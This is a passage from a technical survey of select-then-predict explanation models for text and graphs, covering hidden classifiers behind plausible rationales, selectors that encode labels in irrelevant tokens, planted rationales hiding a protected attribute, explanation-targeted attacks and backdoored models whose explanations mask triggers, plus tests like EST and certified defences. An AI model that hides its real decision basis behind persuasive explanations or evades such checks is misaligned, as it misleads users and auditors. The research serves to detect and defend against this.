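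A user would soon notice this code, so they also describe a version that is harder to spot. The selector picks the three most positive words in the review if the hidden classifier labels it positive, and the three most negative if it labels it negative. The rationales now look reasonable, although the decision still comes from the hidden classifier. A single neural network can learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, so the final model has the standard two parts and no visible sign of the hidden classifier.

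Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is no different from accepting an ordinary classifier's label. They compare the rationale to an image classifier's embedding, the list of numbers that its final layer receives. The final layer's output depends only on the embedding, and embeddings are organised in a meaningful way, yet people rarely treat an embedding as the explanation, because a black box produced it. A rationale is easier to mistake for an explanation because it consists of words.

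This argument doesn't show that ordinary training produces a hidden classifier. To find out how understandable real selectors are, Zheng and colleagues trained two models on sentences from film reviews and swapped one word at a time for a synonym, such as "story" for "narrative". They kept only the swaps that left the predicted label unchanged. A human evaluation of 100 swaps found that the sentiment was unchanged in 91 and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91.

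Swapping a word for a synonym changed the rationale in 22.6% of cases in the original 2016 design and 33.5% in a later design with continuous masks. In the later design, over 70% of the changes affected a word other than the swapped one, often five or more words away. But most swaps that had any effect changed the selection of only one word. In the 2016 design, 78.3% of the changes were at the swapped word, where a slightly weaker synonym might reasonably drop out of the rationale. In the later design, any word with a mask value above zero counts as selected, so some of the changes may have been tiny.

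They then showed graduate students with machine learning knowledge ten examples of a model's selections and asked them to work out which rationale belonged to the original sentence and which to the altered one. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly; guessing would give about 40. The sample is too small to rule out modest skill, but it offers no sign that people can learn a selector's habits from a few examples.

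### What people take a highlight to mean

Lei and colleagues introduced a training objective that rewards only short, coherent selections that predict the label. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read much more than this into highlighted text. They call the extra meaning social attribution, a term from psychology for people's tendency to assign intentions to anything that appears to act, including animated shapes.

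Readers can take a highlight as a summary, where someone picked out the important parts of a text and decided from those parts alone, or as evidence, where someone decided first and then pointed to supporting passages. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. The highlight isn't evidence for an earlier decision, because the official decision comes after the selection. It may not be a neutral summary either, because the selector may have already inferred the label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the sequence in such cases as predict, select, predict.

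Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." People avoid giving a country as their reason for a label. If "Iran" predicts negative labels in the training data better than "disappointed" does, a selector that has learned to imitate human rationales can infer "negative" from "Iran" and show "disappointed". The user sees what looks like an innocent mistake about one word, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have flipped the label. They therefore consider pursuing plausibility an ethical problem, because it rewards explanations for being persuasive.

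*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats the selected words as evidence that has no meaning until someone interprets it. On this view, only the interpretation can match or contradict what people expect.

Jacovi and Goldberg also trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 design and 54.2% for FRESH, compared with 50% for random guessing. On AG News, which has four topics, it was right 41.4% and 35.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

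The AG News result is weak evidence of a code. A mask reveals how long the text is, and a classifier given only the full articles' length and counts of punctuation and capital letters reached 41.4%. The same baseline reached only 51.2% on IMDB, so length can't easily explain the 69.1%. But real evidence might tend to appear in different places in positive and negative IMDB reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't.

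### Perfect predictions from irrelevant nodes

Newer evidence comes from networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Self-explaining graph networks use the same design as the text models, except that the selector picks part of a graph. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove that several popular versions of these networks can reach the lowest possible loss with rationales unrelated to how the networks infer the label.

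In the main example, each graph contains a varying number of red and blue nodes, and the label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no bearing on the label. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pick violet if blue is in the majority and green otherwise. The predictor then only has to learn that violet means positive and green means negative.

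The proof adds up the loss, which for one of the models, SMGNN, combines the prediction error with a penalty of λ/n for each selected node, where n is the number of nodes in the graph. Take a graph with 35 blue nodes, 25 red ones, one green and one violet. A rationale that guarantees the label must include 26 blue nodes, so that blue stays in the majority whatever happens to the others, and its penalty is 26λ/62. The violet node alone predicts the label just as well with a penalty of λ/62, the lowest possible for a non-empty rationale.

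Azzolin and colleagues prove the same for four other models, assuming that the input determines the label, the mask is all-or-nothing, and every graph contains a separate recurring node for each class. They also extend the result to larger patterns that needn't appear in every graph. Jethani and colleagues' earlier proof that a single feature can encode the label relies in much the same way on selecting very little of the input. One consequence is that the green and violet nodes can swap roles without changing the loss, so two models with the same loss can give opposite explanations for the same graph.

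### Planted explanations and accidental ones

A developer who controls training can make a model display misleading rationales. Azzolin and colleagues chose an irrelevant rationale for each class in advance, such as a punctuation mark for each sentiment, and trained three kinds of model on four datasets to display these rationales. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the displayed rationales matched the chosen ones with an F1 of at least 92. Accuracy was never more than 2 points below that of ordinary training. F1 was 59 in the remaining combination, and they attribute this lower score to test texts that differed from the training texts.

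Another of their experiments hid a sensitive attribute behind a plausible explanation. The researchers added colored patches to images of handwritten digits, with each color revealing the class, and treated the color as the protected attribute. The trained models showed the digit itself as the rationale, which earned them a near-perfect plausibility score, an F1 of 99 against what people would expect. But when the researchers gave the patches the color of another class, accuracy fell from 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and from 99.9% to 3.4% for another model, GSAT, which shows that both relied on the color.

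Irrelevant rationales also appeared when no one tried to plant them. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same kinds of model in the ordinary way, tuning them for short rationales. SMGNN classified digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. DIR, limited to 10% of each text, predicted sentiment with 82.5% accuracy. In one run, its rationales for negative texts consistently highlighted the comma and the period.

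This is close to the comma-and-period code that Chang and colleagues described as an illustration in 2019. The researchers had made this outcome more likely by ensuring that every text contained exactly one comma and one period, and by cutting DIR's rationales from 60% of the text to 10%. But it wasn't inevitable, since SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the same texts and GSAT highlighted the digit in the digit images.

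### How EST looks for evidence outside the rationale

Faithfulness metrics are supposed to catch such cases by changing the input and rerunning the model. Some test whether the rationale is sufficient, by changing everything else and checking whether the label stays the same. Others test whether it is necessary, by changing the rationale and checking whether the label changes. Necessity tests do little to detect a code, because the predictor does depend on the violet node.

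Sufficiency tests can also fail if they make only one kind of change. Suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue, and the rationale is the green node. If a test removes everything except the green node, the red and blue counts tie at zero, so the selector picks green again. The label stays negative, and the rationale passes. Removing edges has no effect on the label, because it depends only on node counts.

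Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) keeps the rationale and adds back random parts of the rest of the input. If R is the rationale and G the whole graph, EST calculates

max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′))

where f is the whole model, selector included, and d measures the change in its output. Checking every G′ is impractical, so they drew 50 at random for each graph, keeping each unselected node with a probability of one half and then thinning the edges in the same way. EST rejects the rationale if any draw changes the label or makes the model very unsure of it.

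The table gives the percentage of planted rationales that each metric rejected, as a range across the three kinds of model. Higher is better because all of these rationales are unfaithful.

| Metric | What it changes | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes all but the rationale | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | Removes the rationale | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
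| RFid− | Removes edges outside the rationale | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | Swaps in the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | Removes random nodes and edges outside the rationale | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Suf does as well as EST on digits and molecules, but partly because it rejects too much. When the researchers trained models to display rationales that contained all the relevant information, Suf still rejected 35% to 93% of them, while EST rejected 1% to 7%.

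EST missed about half of the planted rationales on two datasets. For the colored nodes, this is probably because random draws rarely remove a large majority. With 35 blue nodes and 25 red, a draw removes blue's majority about 12% of the time, so 50 draws almost always expose the code. With 60 blue and 20 red, the chance that any of the 50 draws removes the majority is below one in a thousand. Azzolin and colleagues raised the rejection rate for one model to about 65% by using more draws, but a lopsided graph would need far more.

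EST can also reject good explanations, since removing half of a graph's nodes may disrupt the model's prediction for unrelated reasons. The researchers accept this because they consider trusting a bad explanation worse than rejecting a good one. EST doesn't detect padding either. GSAT selected the entire text for every sentiment example, and EST rejected none of those rationales because there was no text outside them to change.

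### The smallest sufficient selection

Even a model without a private code may give an uninformative explanation if it selects the smallest part of the input that supports the label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, call this a trivial explanation and prove that an accurate self-explaining graph network with an all-or-nothing mask reaches its lowest loss exactly when it produces one. The proof assumes that the predictor labels every graph correctly, even isolated fragments, which rules out private codes.

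One model might label a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and another if every node has an edge. For any graph that both label positive, the smallest sufficient selection is a single edge, so their explanations are identical and a user can't tell which rule is in use. The second model would label a three-node graph negative if only two of the nodes were connected. A user would expect the isolated node as the reason, but any of the three will do, because each is isolated when shown alone.

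However, Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest selection is the right target for an important class of tasks. If the label depends on whether the graph contains a certain pattern, such as a group of atoms, then showing the pattern is enough to establish the label, whatever else the graph contains. Similarly, one sentence in a document can be enough to refute a claim. Judging whether a film review is positive on balance is more like counting red and blue nodes. For counting tasks like this, they add a simple rule-based model alongside the selector. On a version of the red and blue task, the combined model relied only on the rule and was 100% accurate.

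### Different runs, different rationales

Explanations can also change when a developer trains the same model again on the same data. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found this in graph networks that differed only in their random seeds. They attribute it to loose limits on length, which let rationales include redundant parts that the prediction doesn't need and that vary from run to run. Combining several trained models reduced the problem.

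Together with Azzolin and colleagues' results, this means that no limit on rationale length is safe, because a loose limit allows padding that varies between runs and a tight one can favor rationales that encode the answer.

The variation across random seeds counts against reading a rationale as the reason the label holds, since that reason doesn't depend on the seed. It counts less against reading the rationale as what the model used, because two trained networks may rely on different features. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) respond by fine-tuning the model to give a consistent explanation when it processes its own rationale again. They found that the inconsistencies were mostly in unimportant features and that the fine-tuning improved explanations on several measures. Self-consistency doesn't rule out codes,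 though, because a selector that receives only the green node picks it again.

### Ten human rights cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested whether rationales give reasons that a specialist would accept. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then applied two extraction methods, MaRC and ISR, to the trained classifier.

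A legal expert read only the extracted text from ten cases and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's rationales met neither criterion in nine cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Another expert, who knew that the court had found a violation in each case, marked whole paragraphs or long passages. These were far more sufficient, though they contained fewer tokens in total (3,959) than MaRC's rationales (5,183).

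MaRC nevertheless did well on the automatic measures of faithfulness, so text that strongly affects a classifier can be useless to a lawyer. On a scale where higher is better, MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction depends on the rationale. Random selections scored 0.25 and 0.45.

The study provides no evidence about collusion, because LEGAL-BERT received the full facts and no selector was trained with it. It also can't show whether the extraction methods or the classifier were at fault. If LEGAL-BERT relied on dates and fragments, Namazov and colleagues' extraction methods exposed a bad classifier, as an explanation should. ISR's broken phrases may also be partly due to its settings, which capped the length of each phrase. The sample was small, with one expert judging ten cases, which the researchers attributed to cost.

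### Which objections the replies meet

Supporters of constrained training can respond to the objection that a rationale may be a private code, but Azzolin and colleagues doubt that constrained methods rule codes out. They point out that DIR has a safeguard similar to the complement predictor and still produced codes when its rationales were short. GSAT, like FR, shares an encoder between selector and predictor. In one run it mostly picked a single red or blue node, which doesn't show that the model counts all the red and blue nodes. This is a milder failure than picking a green or violet node, since the node's color is at least relevant.

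Their objection to A2I is less convincing. They argue that A2I assumes evidence for a class is more common in that class, which may not hold for graphs, but they didn't test this. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so A2I's attacker could always find them. The harder problem is that no single node can replace those nodes as evidence, so breaking the code would probably reduce accuracy.

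SUWR, which reveals the input in rounds, does more to counter Zheng and colleagues' example. The hidden classifier in that example needs the whole review, but SUWR's selector receives only text that ends up in the rationale. SUWR still doesn't explain why the selector chose one piece of text over another, so it meets only half of their demand.

Measuring soundness guards better against planted codes because it doesn't rely on the developer's honesty. In the colored graphs, Morgana could show the violet node from any negative graph, and the predictor would wrongly answer "positive". In the census experiment, a soundness requirement broke the code that concealed applicants' sex. Measuring soundness would also help with the film review, since Morgana could take "disappointed" from a positive review that says "not disappointed". But if the review had also called the film "unwatchable", the selector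 could infer the label from "Iran" and show "unwatchable", which would pass because it is strong evidence. High soundness therefore shows that the selected text supports the label, but doesn't show that the text caused the decision.

An audit with EST looks for that missing cause directly, since removing "Iran" might change the label even while "unwatchable" stays in place. The auditor only needs to run the model on altered inputs and does not need access to its training. However, EST rejected only 51% to 54% of the misleading rationales on the digits with colored patches, and Azzolin and colleagues did not test it on models trained to evade it. Asking experts to judge the rationales is expensive, and language models are not yet a dependable substitute. Namazov and colleagues tried three open models, and the best had an agreement score of 0.40 with their expert on sufficiency (0 is chance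 and 1 is perfect), with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy, predict-select-verify, changes how the highlight should be read. The predictor first labels the full text. The selector then looks for a passage that leads the same predictor to the same label, and the developer presents that passage as supporting evidence. This matches one of the two ways people read a highlight, and it does not reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues object that a predictor may respond arbitrarily to text with words missing, although Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including randomly masked texts in training.

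The remedy also removes the guarantee that unselected text has no effect on the decision. The bank that hides its use of addresses could still show a weak sentence about income, and the verification would succeed if that sentence alone also led the predictor to reject.

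## Do the defences hold when the explanation itself is attacked?

Researchers have tested most of these defences only on ordinary text or against attacks meant to flip the label. Zhang and colleagues' attack, UAT2E, degrades the rationale without changing the label. It appears to be the only published attack of its kind on select-then-predict models for text.

### What counts as a fragile explanation

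UAT2E inserts the same meaningless words into every text in a dataset. The attacker looks for the insertion that maximises

E[D_z(Z′, Z) − β · D_y(Ŷ′, Ŷ)]

Z and Ŷ are the rationale and the prediction for the original text, Z′ and Ŷ′ are those for the altered text, and E is the average over all texts. D_z measures how much the rationale changes, and D_y how much the prediction changes. The weight β, which the researchers set to 0.9, penalises changes to the prediction. A model's explanations are fragile if some insertion makes D_z large while D_y stays small.

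The altered text is longer than the original, so the two rationales don't line up word for word. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare masks in two ways. The untargeted attack compares only the original words and is designed to change which of them the selector picks. The targeted attack is designed to make the selector pick only the inserted words.

In the earlier 15-token beer review, the rationale is "huge", "tan", "thick" and "lacing". If an insertion makes the selector keep only "tan" and pick three inserted words, three of the 15 original tokens are no longer selected, so the untargeted difference is 3/15, or 0.2. If the selector instead keeps all four words and adds the three inserted ones, the untargeted difference is zero even though three of the seven selected words are nonsense, a case the targeted attack covers.

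The attacker has full access to the finished model, including its structure, gradients and word vectors, but can't interfere with its training. In the standard setting, the attack adds 25 tokens, about 15% of an average beer review after the insertion. The results therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do with a conspicuous edit.

Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests, each averaged over five random seeds. They attacked five models: the original 2016 design; VIB and SPECTRA, the two models from Chen and colleagues' study of added sentences; FR, whose two networks share an encoder; and DR, whose predictor learns more slowly than its selector. They trained each model on the five standard datasets, with either BERT or a small recurrent network and with or without human-marked rationales, then tried both versions of the attack.

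### What happened to the rationales

All five models were fragile. The clearest figures come from beer reviews, where the researchers attacked SPECTRA once with UAT2E and once with hand-written sentences like those Chen and colleagues used.

| | UAT2E | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 76.9% |
| Overlap with human marks (0 to 100) | 38.6 → 26.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |
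| Inserted tokens that the selector picked | 51.1% | 14.9% |

The two attacks do almost opposite damage. A developer who tested SPECTRA with hand-written sentences would have found a problem with its labels and little wrong with its rationales. Under UAT2E, a developer who watched only the accuracy would have noticed nothing. (The paper gives the drop in overlap for hand-written sentences as 3.95 points, although its own scores differ by only 1.26. The contrast holds either way.)

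In this case, SPECTRA still selected most of the real evidence under the UAT2E attack. It kept 58% of the words it had originally selected, including 83% of those that people had also marked. Losing the other 17% of the marked words would by itself lower the overlap from 38.6 to about 32 at worst, so the rest of the drop must come from irrelevant words that the selector added. This also helps explain why the label did not change, since the predictor still received most of the evidence along with the irrelevant words.

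Zhang and colleagues then examined what the affected rationales contained. For six pairings of model and dataset, they report how often the attack caused a particular problem:

| Model | Dataset | Selection shifted to | Share of affected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | Beer | Meaningless tokens | 57.0% |
| 2016 design | Hotel | Spuriously correlated text | 68.4% |
| DR | Beer | Text not about appearance | 48.1% |
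| FR | Hotel | Meaningless tokens | 66.6% |
| VIB | MultiRC | Spuriously correlated text | 42.6% |
| SPECTRA | FEVER | Meaningless tokens | 60.7% |

These percentages are shares of the examples that the attack affected, not success rates, and they don't indicate how many examples it affected. Each row covers a single problem, so the table can't show whether FR or DR resists the attack better.

Even so, the rows for FR and DR suggest that a defence against collusion may not protect the rationale from attack. FR is meant to keep selectors from settling on hyphens and periods, but under attack its selector went back to meaningless tokens. DR was no safer against off-topic text, though it was not designed to deal with correlations between aspects. Both methods change how the two networks adapt to each other on ordinary reviews, without training the selector on reviews that have strange text inserted.

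Zhang and colleagues go further and attribute the fragility to degeneration and spurious correlation, which they regard as inherent defects of these models. The evidence for that is weaker. A selector that picks punctuation under attack need not be colluding with its predictor, because neural networks generally respond erratically to inputs optimised against them. To connect the fragility to collusion, one would have to show that models with less collusion before the attack are also less affected by it.

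### Why a fixed budget makes comparison difficult

VIB's rationales changed in length much less than those of the other models because VIB always keeps a fixed share of the text, so this stability is not evidence of robustness. The 2016 design, FR and DR decide on each word separately, which allows their rationales to grow.

Suppose an attacker gets ten inserted words into a 20-word rationale. A model with a fixed budget of 20 words has to drop ten of the original words, while a model without a budget can keep them all and let the rationale grow to 30. The fixed-budget model therefore looks more stable than the other if the developer measures length, but less stable if the developer measures how many of the original words survive.

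When Zhang and colleagues made VIB sample words the same way as the other models, the length of its rationales changed more under attack. They therefore warn against ranking the five models and compare each model only with its own behaviour before the attack.

### BERT, human marks and adversarial training

A stronger encoder did not prevent the damage. On the datasets where models select whole sentences, BERT produced better rationales than the recurrent network before the attack. Under attack, it usually lost more points of overlap with human marks, and the share of text it selected grew more. However, it lost a smaller fraction of its original score. For example, a fall from 60 to 45 is larger in points than a fall from 30 to 20, but it is a loss of a quarter instead of a third. Whether BERT makes explanations "more susceptible", as Zhang and colleagues put it, therefore depends on the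 measure.

Training on human-marked rationales had a similar result. Under attack, these models picked more meaningless and inserted words and dropped some of the marked words they had picked before. They still kept a larger share of the marked words than of the other words they had picked, so most of the changes involved words that didn't matter. Models trained on human marks also picked more inserted text in the earlier studies of added sentences, but those sentences resembled the claim, whereas UAT2E inserts nonsense.

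Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT and human marks give the model more accurate gradients, which the attacker can use. If so, part of the difference comes from how well the attack works, not how stable the model is. A model whose gradients mislead the attacker would look robust until someone attacked it without using them.

Adversarial training for predictions didn't reliably help either. The researchers trained the 2016 design on the altered film reviews and MultiRC documents from the AT-BMC study, then ran the untargeted attack. The rationales were not significantly more stable, and on film reviews the attack hurt the recurrent version more than it had without this training. The test is narrow because the altered training texts contain swapped words, whereas UAT2E inserts new ones.

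There is also reason to expect prediction robustness to help little here, because UAT2E requires the label to stay the same. A predictor that gives the right label despite a damaged rationale already meets half of the attacker's objective, which leaves the attacker freer to interfere with the selection.

The attack can work without access to the model it targets. Zhang and colleagues found insertions using one BERT-based model and tested them on the others, using beer reviews, film reviews and FEVER. The effect was only slightly weaker, although the selectors picked fewer of the inserted words. The source and target models had the same encoder and training data, so an attacker who knows neither might do worse.

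### A backdoor planted during training

*Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that, unlike UAT2E, tamper with training to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that gives any text containing a certain trigger the attacker's chosen label. The paper tests two ordinary poisoning methods and one tailored to select-then-predict models. The table shows the percentage of texts with the trigger that received the attacker's label, for models with the small recurrent network.

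| Dataset and trigger | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | Tailored attack | Tailored attack with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, words | 7.6 | 47.1–61.2 | 100 | 83.2–99.9 |
| FEVER, sentence | 26.9 | 51.4–61.8 | 100 | 89.1–93.2 |
| MultiRC, words | 64.2 | 84.0–89.1 | 100 | 91.3–100 |
| MultiRC, sentence | 75.0 | 87.9–91.1 | 100 | 94.4–98.3 |

On FEVER, ordinary poisoning worked only about half the time. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the selector often leaves out a trigger that doesn't fit the text, so the predictor never receives it. This gives some support to treating selection as a filter, but the protection disappeared once the attack took the selector into account.

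Performance on clean text would not have revealed the backdoor. With the tailored attack, the backdoored model's accuracy was at most 1.6 points below the clean model's, and its overlap with human annotations was at most 0.3 points below. In two of the four settings, both were slightly higher.

On MultiRC, a clean model already gave the attacker's label to 64% or 75% of texts with the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for only the remaining 25 to 36 points of the attack's success rate. The attack's effect is clearer under the four defences, which cut the clean model's rate to between 11% and 31% while the tailored attack's rate stayed above 91%. One of these defences trained the model on the attacker's own triggers, which a real defender wouldn't have, and the attack still succeeded 83% to 100% of the time across the two datasets.

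This attacker is much more powerful than an outsider who slips a few reviews into a dataset. Kong and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the model and controls its training, as when a developer publishes a compromised model for others to download. Their results are therefore more relevant to the risk of trusting a downloaded model than to the risk from poisoned data alone.

The experiment also measures whether the attack flips labels, not whether it damages explanations. The finding that rationales stayed good applies to clean text. When the trigger is present, it reaches the predictor as part of the rationale, so a careful user could see it there. To that extent the explanation still works, but the study doesn't test whether people would notice an odd word among sensible ones.

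An attacker could also try to disguise the explanation. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines this for language models that classify a text and quote evidence for their answer. These models write their explanations instead of predicting from a selection, so the quoted text may not have influenced the label. The researchers trained backdoored models to give the attacker's label with a plausible explanation grounded in the text. Their best check for unsupported explanations still missed 46% to 63% of attacks when allowed to flag 10% of clean texts by mistake, and 43% to 51% when allowed to flag 20%. They consider this good enough to help decide which cases a person should review, but not to block attacks automatically.

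### A guarantee for explanations of graphs

Explanations of graph networks are open to the same kind of attack. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), the attacker changes a few edges so that the predicted label stays correct but the edges offered as the explanation change as much as possible. The same five researchers later built XGNNCert, a defence with a proof of robustness. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first of its kind.

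For a given graph, XGNNCert calculates a number M. If an attacker changes at most M edges, XGNNCert guarantees that the label stays the same and that at least λ of the k edges in the explanation remain. The attacker may add edges or delete ones outside the explanation. Li and colleagues exclude deleting edges in the explanation because, they argue, a user would easily notice.

The method works by voting:

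1. A fixed rule assigns every possible edge to one of T groups, 70 by default. The rule uses only the numbers of the two nodes that the edge connects.
2. For each group, the method builds a small graph from the real edges in that group. It then adds all the possible edges from some of the other groups, whether or not they exist in the real graph.
3. An ordinary classifier labels each of the 70 graphs, and the most common label wins.
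4. An ordinary explainer scores the edges in each graph that received the winning label. Each edge gets a vote whenever its score is near the top, and the k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

The proof depends on the second step. The added edges are the same whatever the attacker does, so changing one real edge alters only one of the 70 graphs. That graph can take at most one vote from the leader and give one to a rival, which closes the gap between them by two. Leaving aside the rule for ties, M must satisfy two conditions:

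- n_y − n_b > 2M
- n_l − n_h > 2M

In the first, n_y and n_b are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The second concerns the explanation. Suppose it has k = 5 edges and the developer wants at least λ = 2 of them to survive. To leave only one, the attacker must get four outside edges to rank above the explanation's second-ranked edge. So n_l is the number of votes for that second-ranked edge, and n_h is the number for the fourth-ranked outside edge, counting edges the attacker could add.

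If the labels have 50 and 20 votes, the label can withstand 14 changes. If the edges have 30 and 19 votes, the explanation can withstand only 5, so M is 5. A guarantee for the label doesn't carry over to the explanation because the two have separate margins.

On one artificial dataset, whose graphs average 15.6 edges, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five explanatory edges would survive an average of 6.2 changes. (The paper's description of the dataset lists six explanatory edges.) That is many changes for such small graphs, but the guarantee also allows most of the explanation to be replaced.

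In practice, the method did better than its guarantee. When Li and colleagues used their earlier attack to change two edges, between 0% and 7.4% of the explanatory edges changed, depending on the dataset. With V-InfoR, a defence without a proven guarantee, between 48.4% and 83.8% changed.

This protection requires running the model once for every group, and it usually makes explanations of unattacked graphs somewhat worse. With 70 groups and the default explainer, the share of correct explanatory edges fell from 0.745 to 0.729 on one artificial dataset, and from 0.531 to 0.373 on a set of real molecules. Adding the possible edges is essential, because without them the share fell to about 0.1 or lower on every dataset and the guarantee no longer covered any changes.

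### Whether the guarantee carries over to rationales

XGNNCert accepts any explainer that scores edges, as a selector does, so a developer could combine votes from many copies of a selector in the same way. But XGNNCert's label comes from a separate vote among classifiers that receive whole graphs, so edges outside the explanation can affect it. A select-then-predict model that adopted the method unchanged would lose its main advantage, the certainty that the predictor uses only the selected input.

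The developer could restore this by passing the winning edges to a predictor. If the guarantee covered all k edges, the predictor would receive the same rationale after the attack, so the label would stay the same too. If it covered only two of five edges, the other three could change, and the label might change with them. However, the full explanation is the hardest to certify, and its guarantee holds against the fewest changes by an attacker.

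Text raises a further problem because inserting a word at the start of a review shifts the position of every word after it, whereas an edge between nodes 3 and 8 keeps its identity when another edge is added. If the groups depended on position, one insertion could alter all of them. Grouping by the word itself would avoid this but split phrases such as "not bad" across groups. It is also unclear what would replace the possible edges, since a text has no manageable list of words that could have appeared in it.

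*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) certifies that an explanation will include a certain share of the words an attacker has changed. It applies to classifiers that vote over many copies of a text, each with words removed at random. The default is 10,000 copies with 80% of the words removed. *EnsembleSHAP* counts finding the attacker's words in the explanation as a success, because they may be responsible for the label. UAT2E counts the same outcome as a failure, because its insertions are meant to have no effect on the label. The right view depends on whether the words influenced the decision.

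*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) takes an explanation as given and certifies that the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to it, either always or with a known frequency. This checks whether the explanation is sufficient, but does not guarantee that the model would choose the same explanation for an altered input.

None of these guarantees addresses collusion, because stability protects a rationale from outsiders whether it is good or bad. In the graphs with red and blue nodes, a selector that always signals the majority with a green or violet node could still have a very stable explanation.

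### Defences that have not faced such an attack

No published work appears to test A2I, the Merlin-Arthur classifier, REAL-X or SUWR under an attack that alters the input to change the rationale. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate for A2I, but their attacker, like Morgana, only selects from unaltered inputs. Turan and colleagues measure soundness against Morgana's selections of concepts, not against images edited to mislead the model that names the concepts.

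A2I, the Merlin-Arthur classifier and REAL-X might still make the attack harder to hide, because each trains its predictor not to commit to a label when the selected words are uninformative. If an attacker replaced the whole rationale with nonsense, the prediction would probably change, revealing that something was wrong. To keep the label, the attacker would have to leave some real evidence in the rationale. This would not prevent the kind of padding seen with SPECTRA, and it would work only if the predictor treated the attacker's odd insertions like the uninformative words it saw in training.

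SUWR offers firmer but limited protection. Oosterhuis and colleagues designed it so that nothing outside the rationale can affect the selection. Suppose an attacker alters some fields in a loan application. With the same random draws, the selector makes the same choices as before until it reveals an altered field. So if the rationale changes, it must contain at least one of the attacker's edits, where a user or auditor can find it. The same holds for words swapped in place, but SUWR doesn't help much against inserted text, because an insertion changes the content of every later position.

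*Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* trains a selector to leave out inserted tokens. This selector is the most direct candidate for a defence, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it among the models they attacked. It was already less reliable when people had rewritten the attack sentences, even though those sentences were still readable text aimed at the label. An attacker with access to the selector could search for words it has not learned to reject.

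## Can evaluation tell a sound rationale from a gamed one?

Zhang and colleagues call the rationales they attacked fragile because certain scores got worse. Every claim that a defence works also depends on scores, so it matters whether a bad rationale can score well.

One invented sentence, from a review that praises a beer's appearance, is enough to work through the main metrics. It has ten tokens, counting the period:

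pours dark with thick lacing and huge tan head .

Suppose a person marks "thick lacing" and "huge tan head" as the reasons for the positive label, while the selector picks "dark", "thick", "lacing" and "huge". As masks, the two choices are:

- person: 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0
- selector: 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0

### Overlap with human marks

The person also marked three of the selector's four tokens, so precision is 3/4. They marked five tokens in total, so recall is 3/5. Token F1 combines the two as 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67.

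Intersection over union, a stricter measure, divides the three shared tokens by the six that either the person or the selector chose, which gives 0.50. ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, also scores whole phrases. A selected phrase counts as a match if its intersection over union with a marked phrase is above 0.5. "Thick lacing" matches, but "huge" covers only a third of "huge tan head", and "dark" matches nothing. One of the three selected phrases and one of the two marked phrases match, for an F1 of 0.40. The same selection therefore scores 0.67, 0.50 or 0.40, depending on the measure.

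Individual annotators don't match the reference marks perfectly either. DeYoung and colleagues measured their average token F1 at 0.80 on Movies, 0.75 on MultiRC and 0.87 on FEVER. Recall is also unreliable where annotators marked enough evidence to determine the label but not all of it, because a selector that finds other good evidence gets no credit for it.

Overlap with human-marked evidence exposes failures that accuracy hides. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists ERASER results for the original 2016 design, trained without those marks. On MultiRC, its F1 for predicting the label was 64.8, close to the 67.4 of the best model listed, but its overlap with the marked evidence was zero. On FEVER, it scored 71.8 for the label and again zero for overlap. People marked about a fifth of the text in both datasets, so even random selections would overlap a little. The zeros suggest that the selector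 picked almost nothing, or always picked from places where the evidence never appears.

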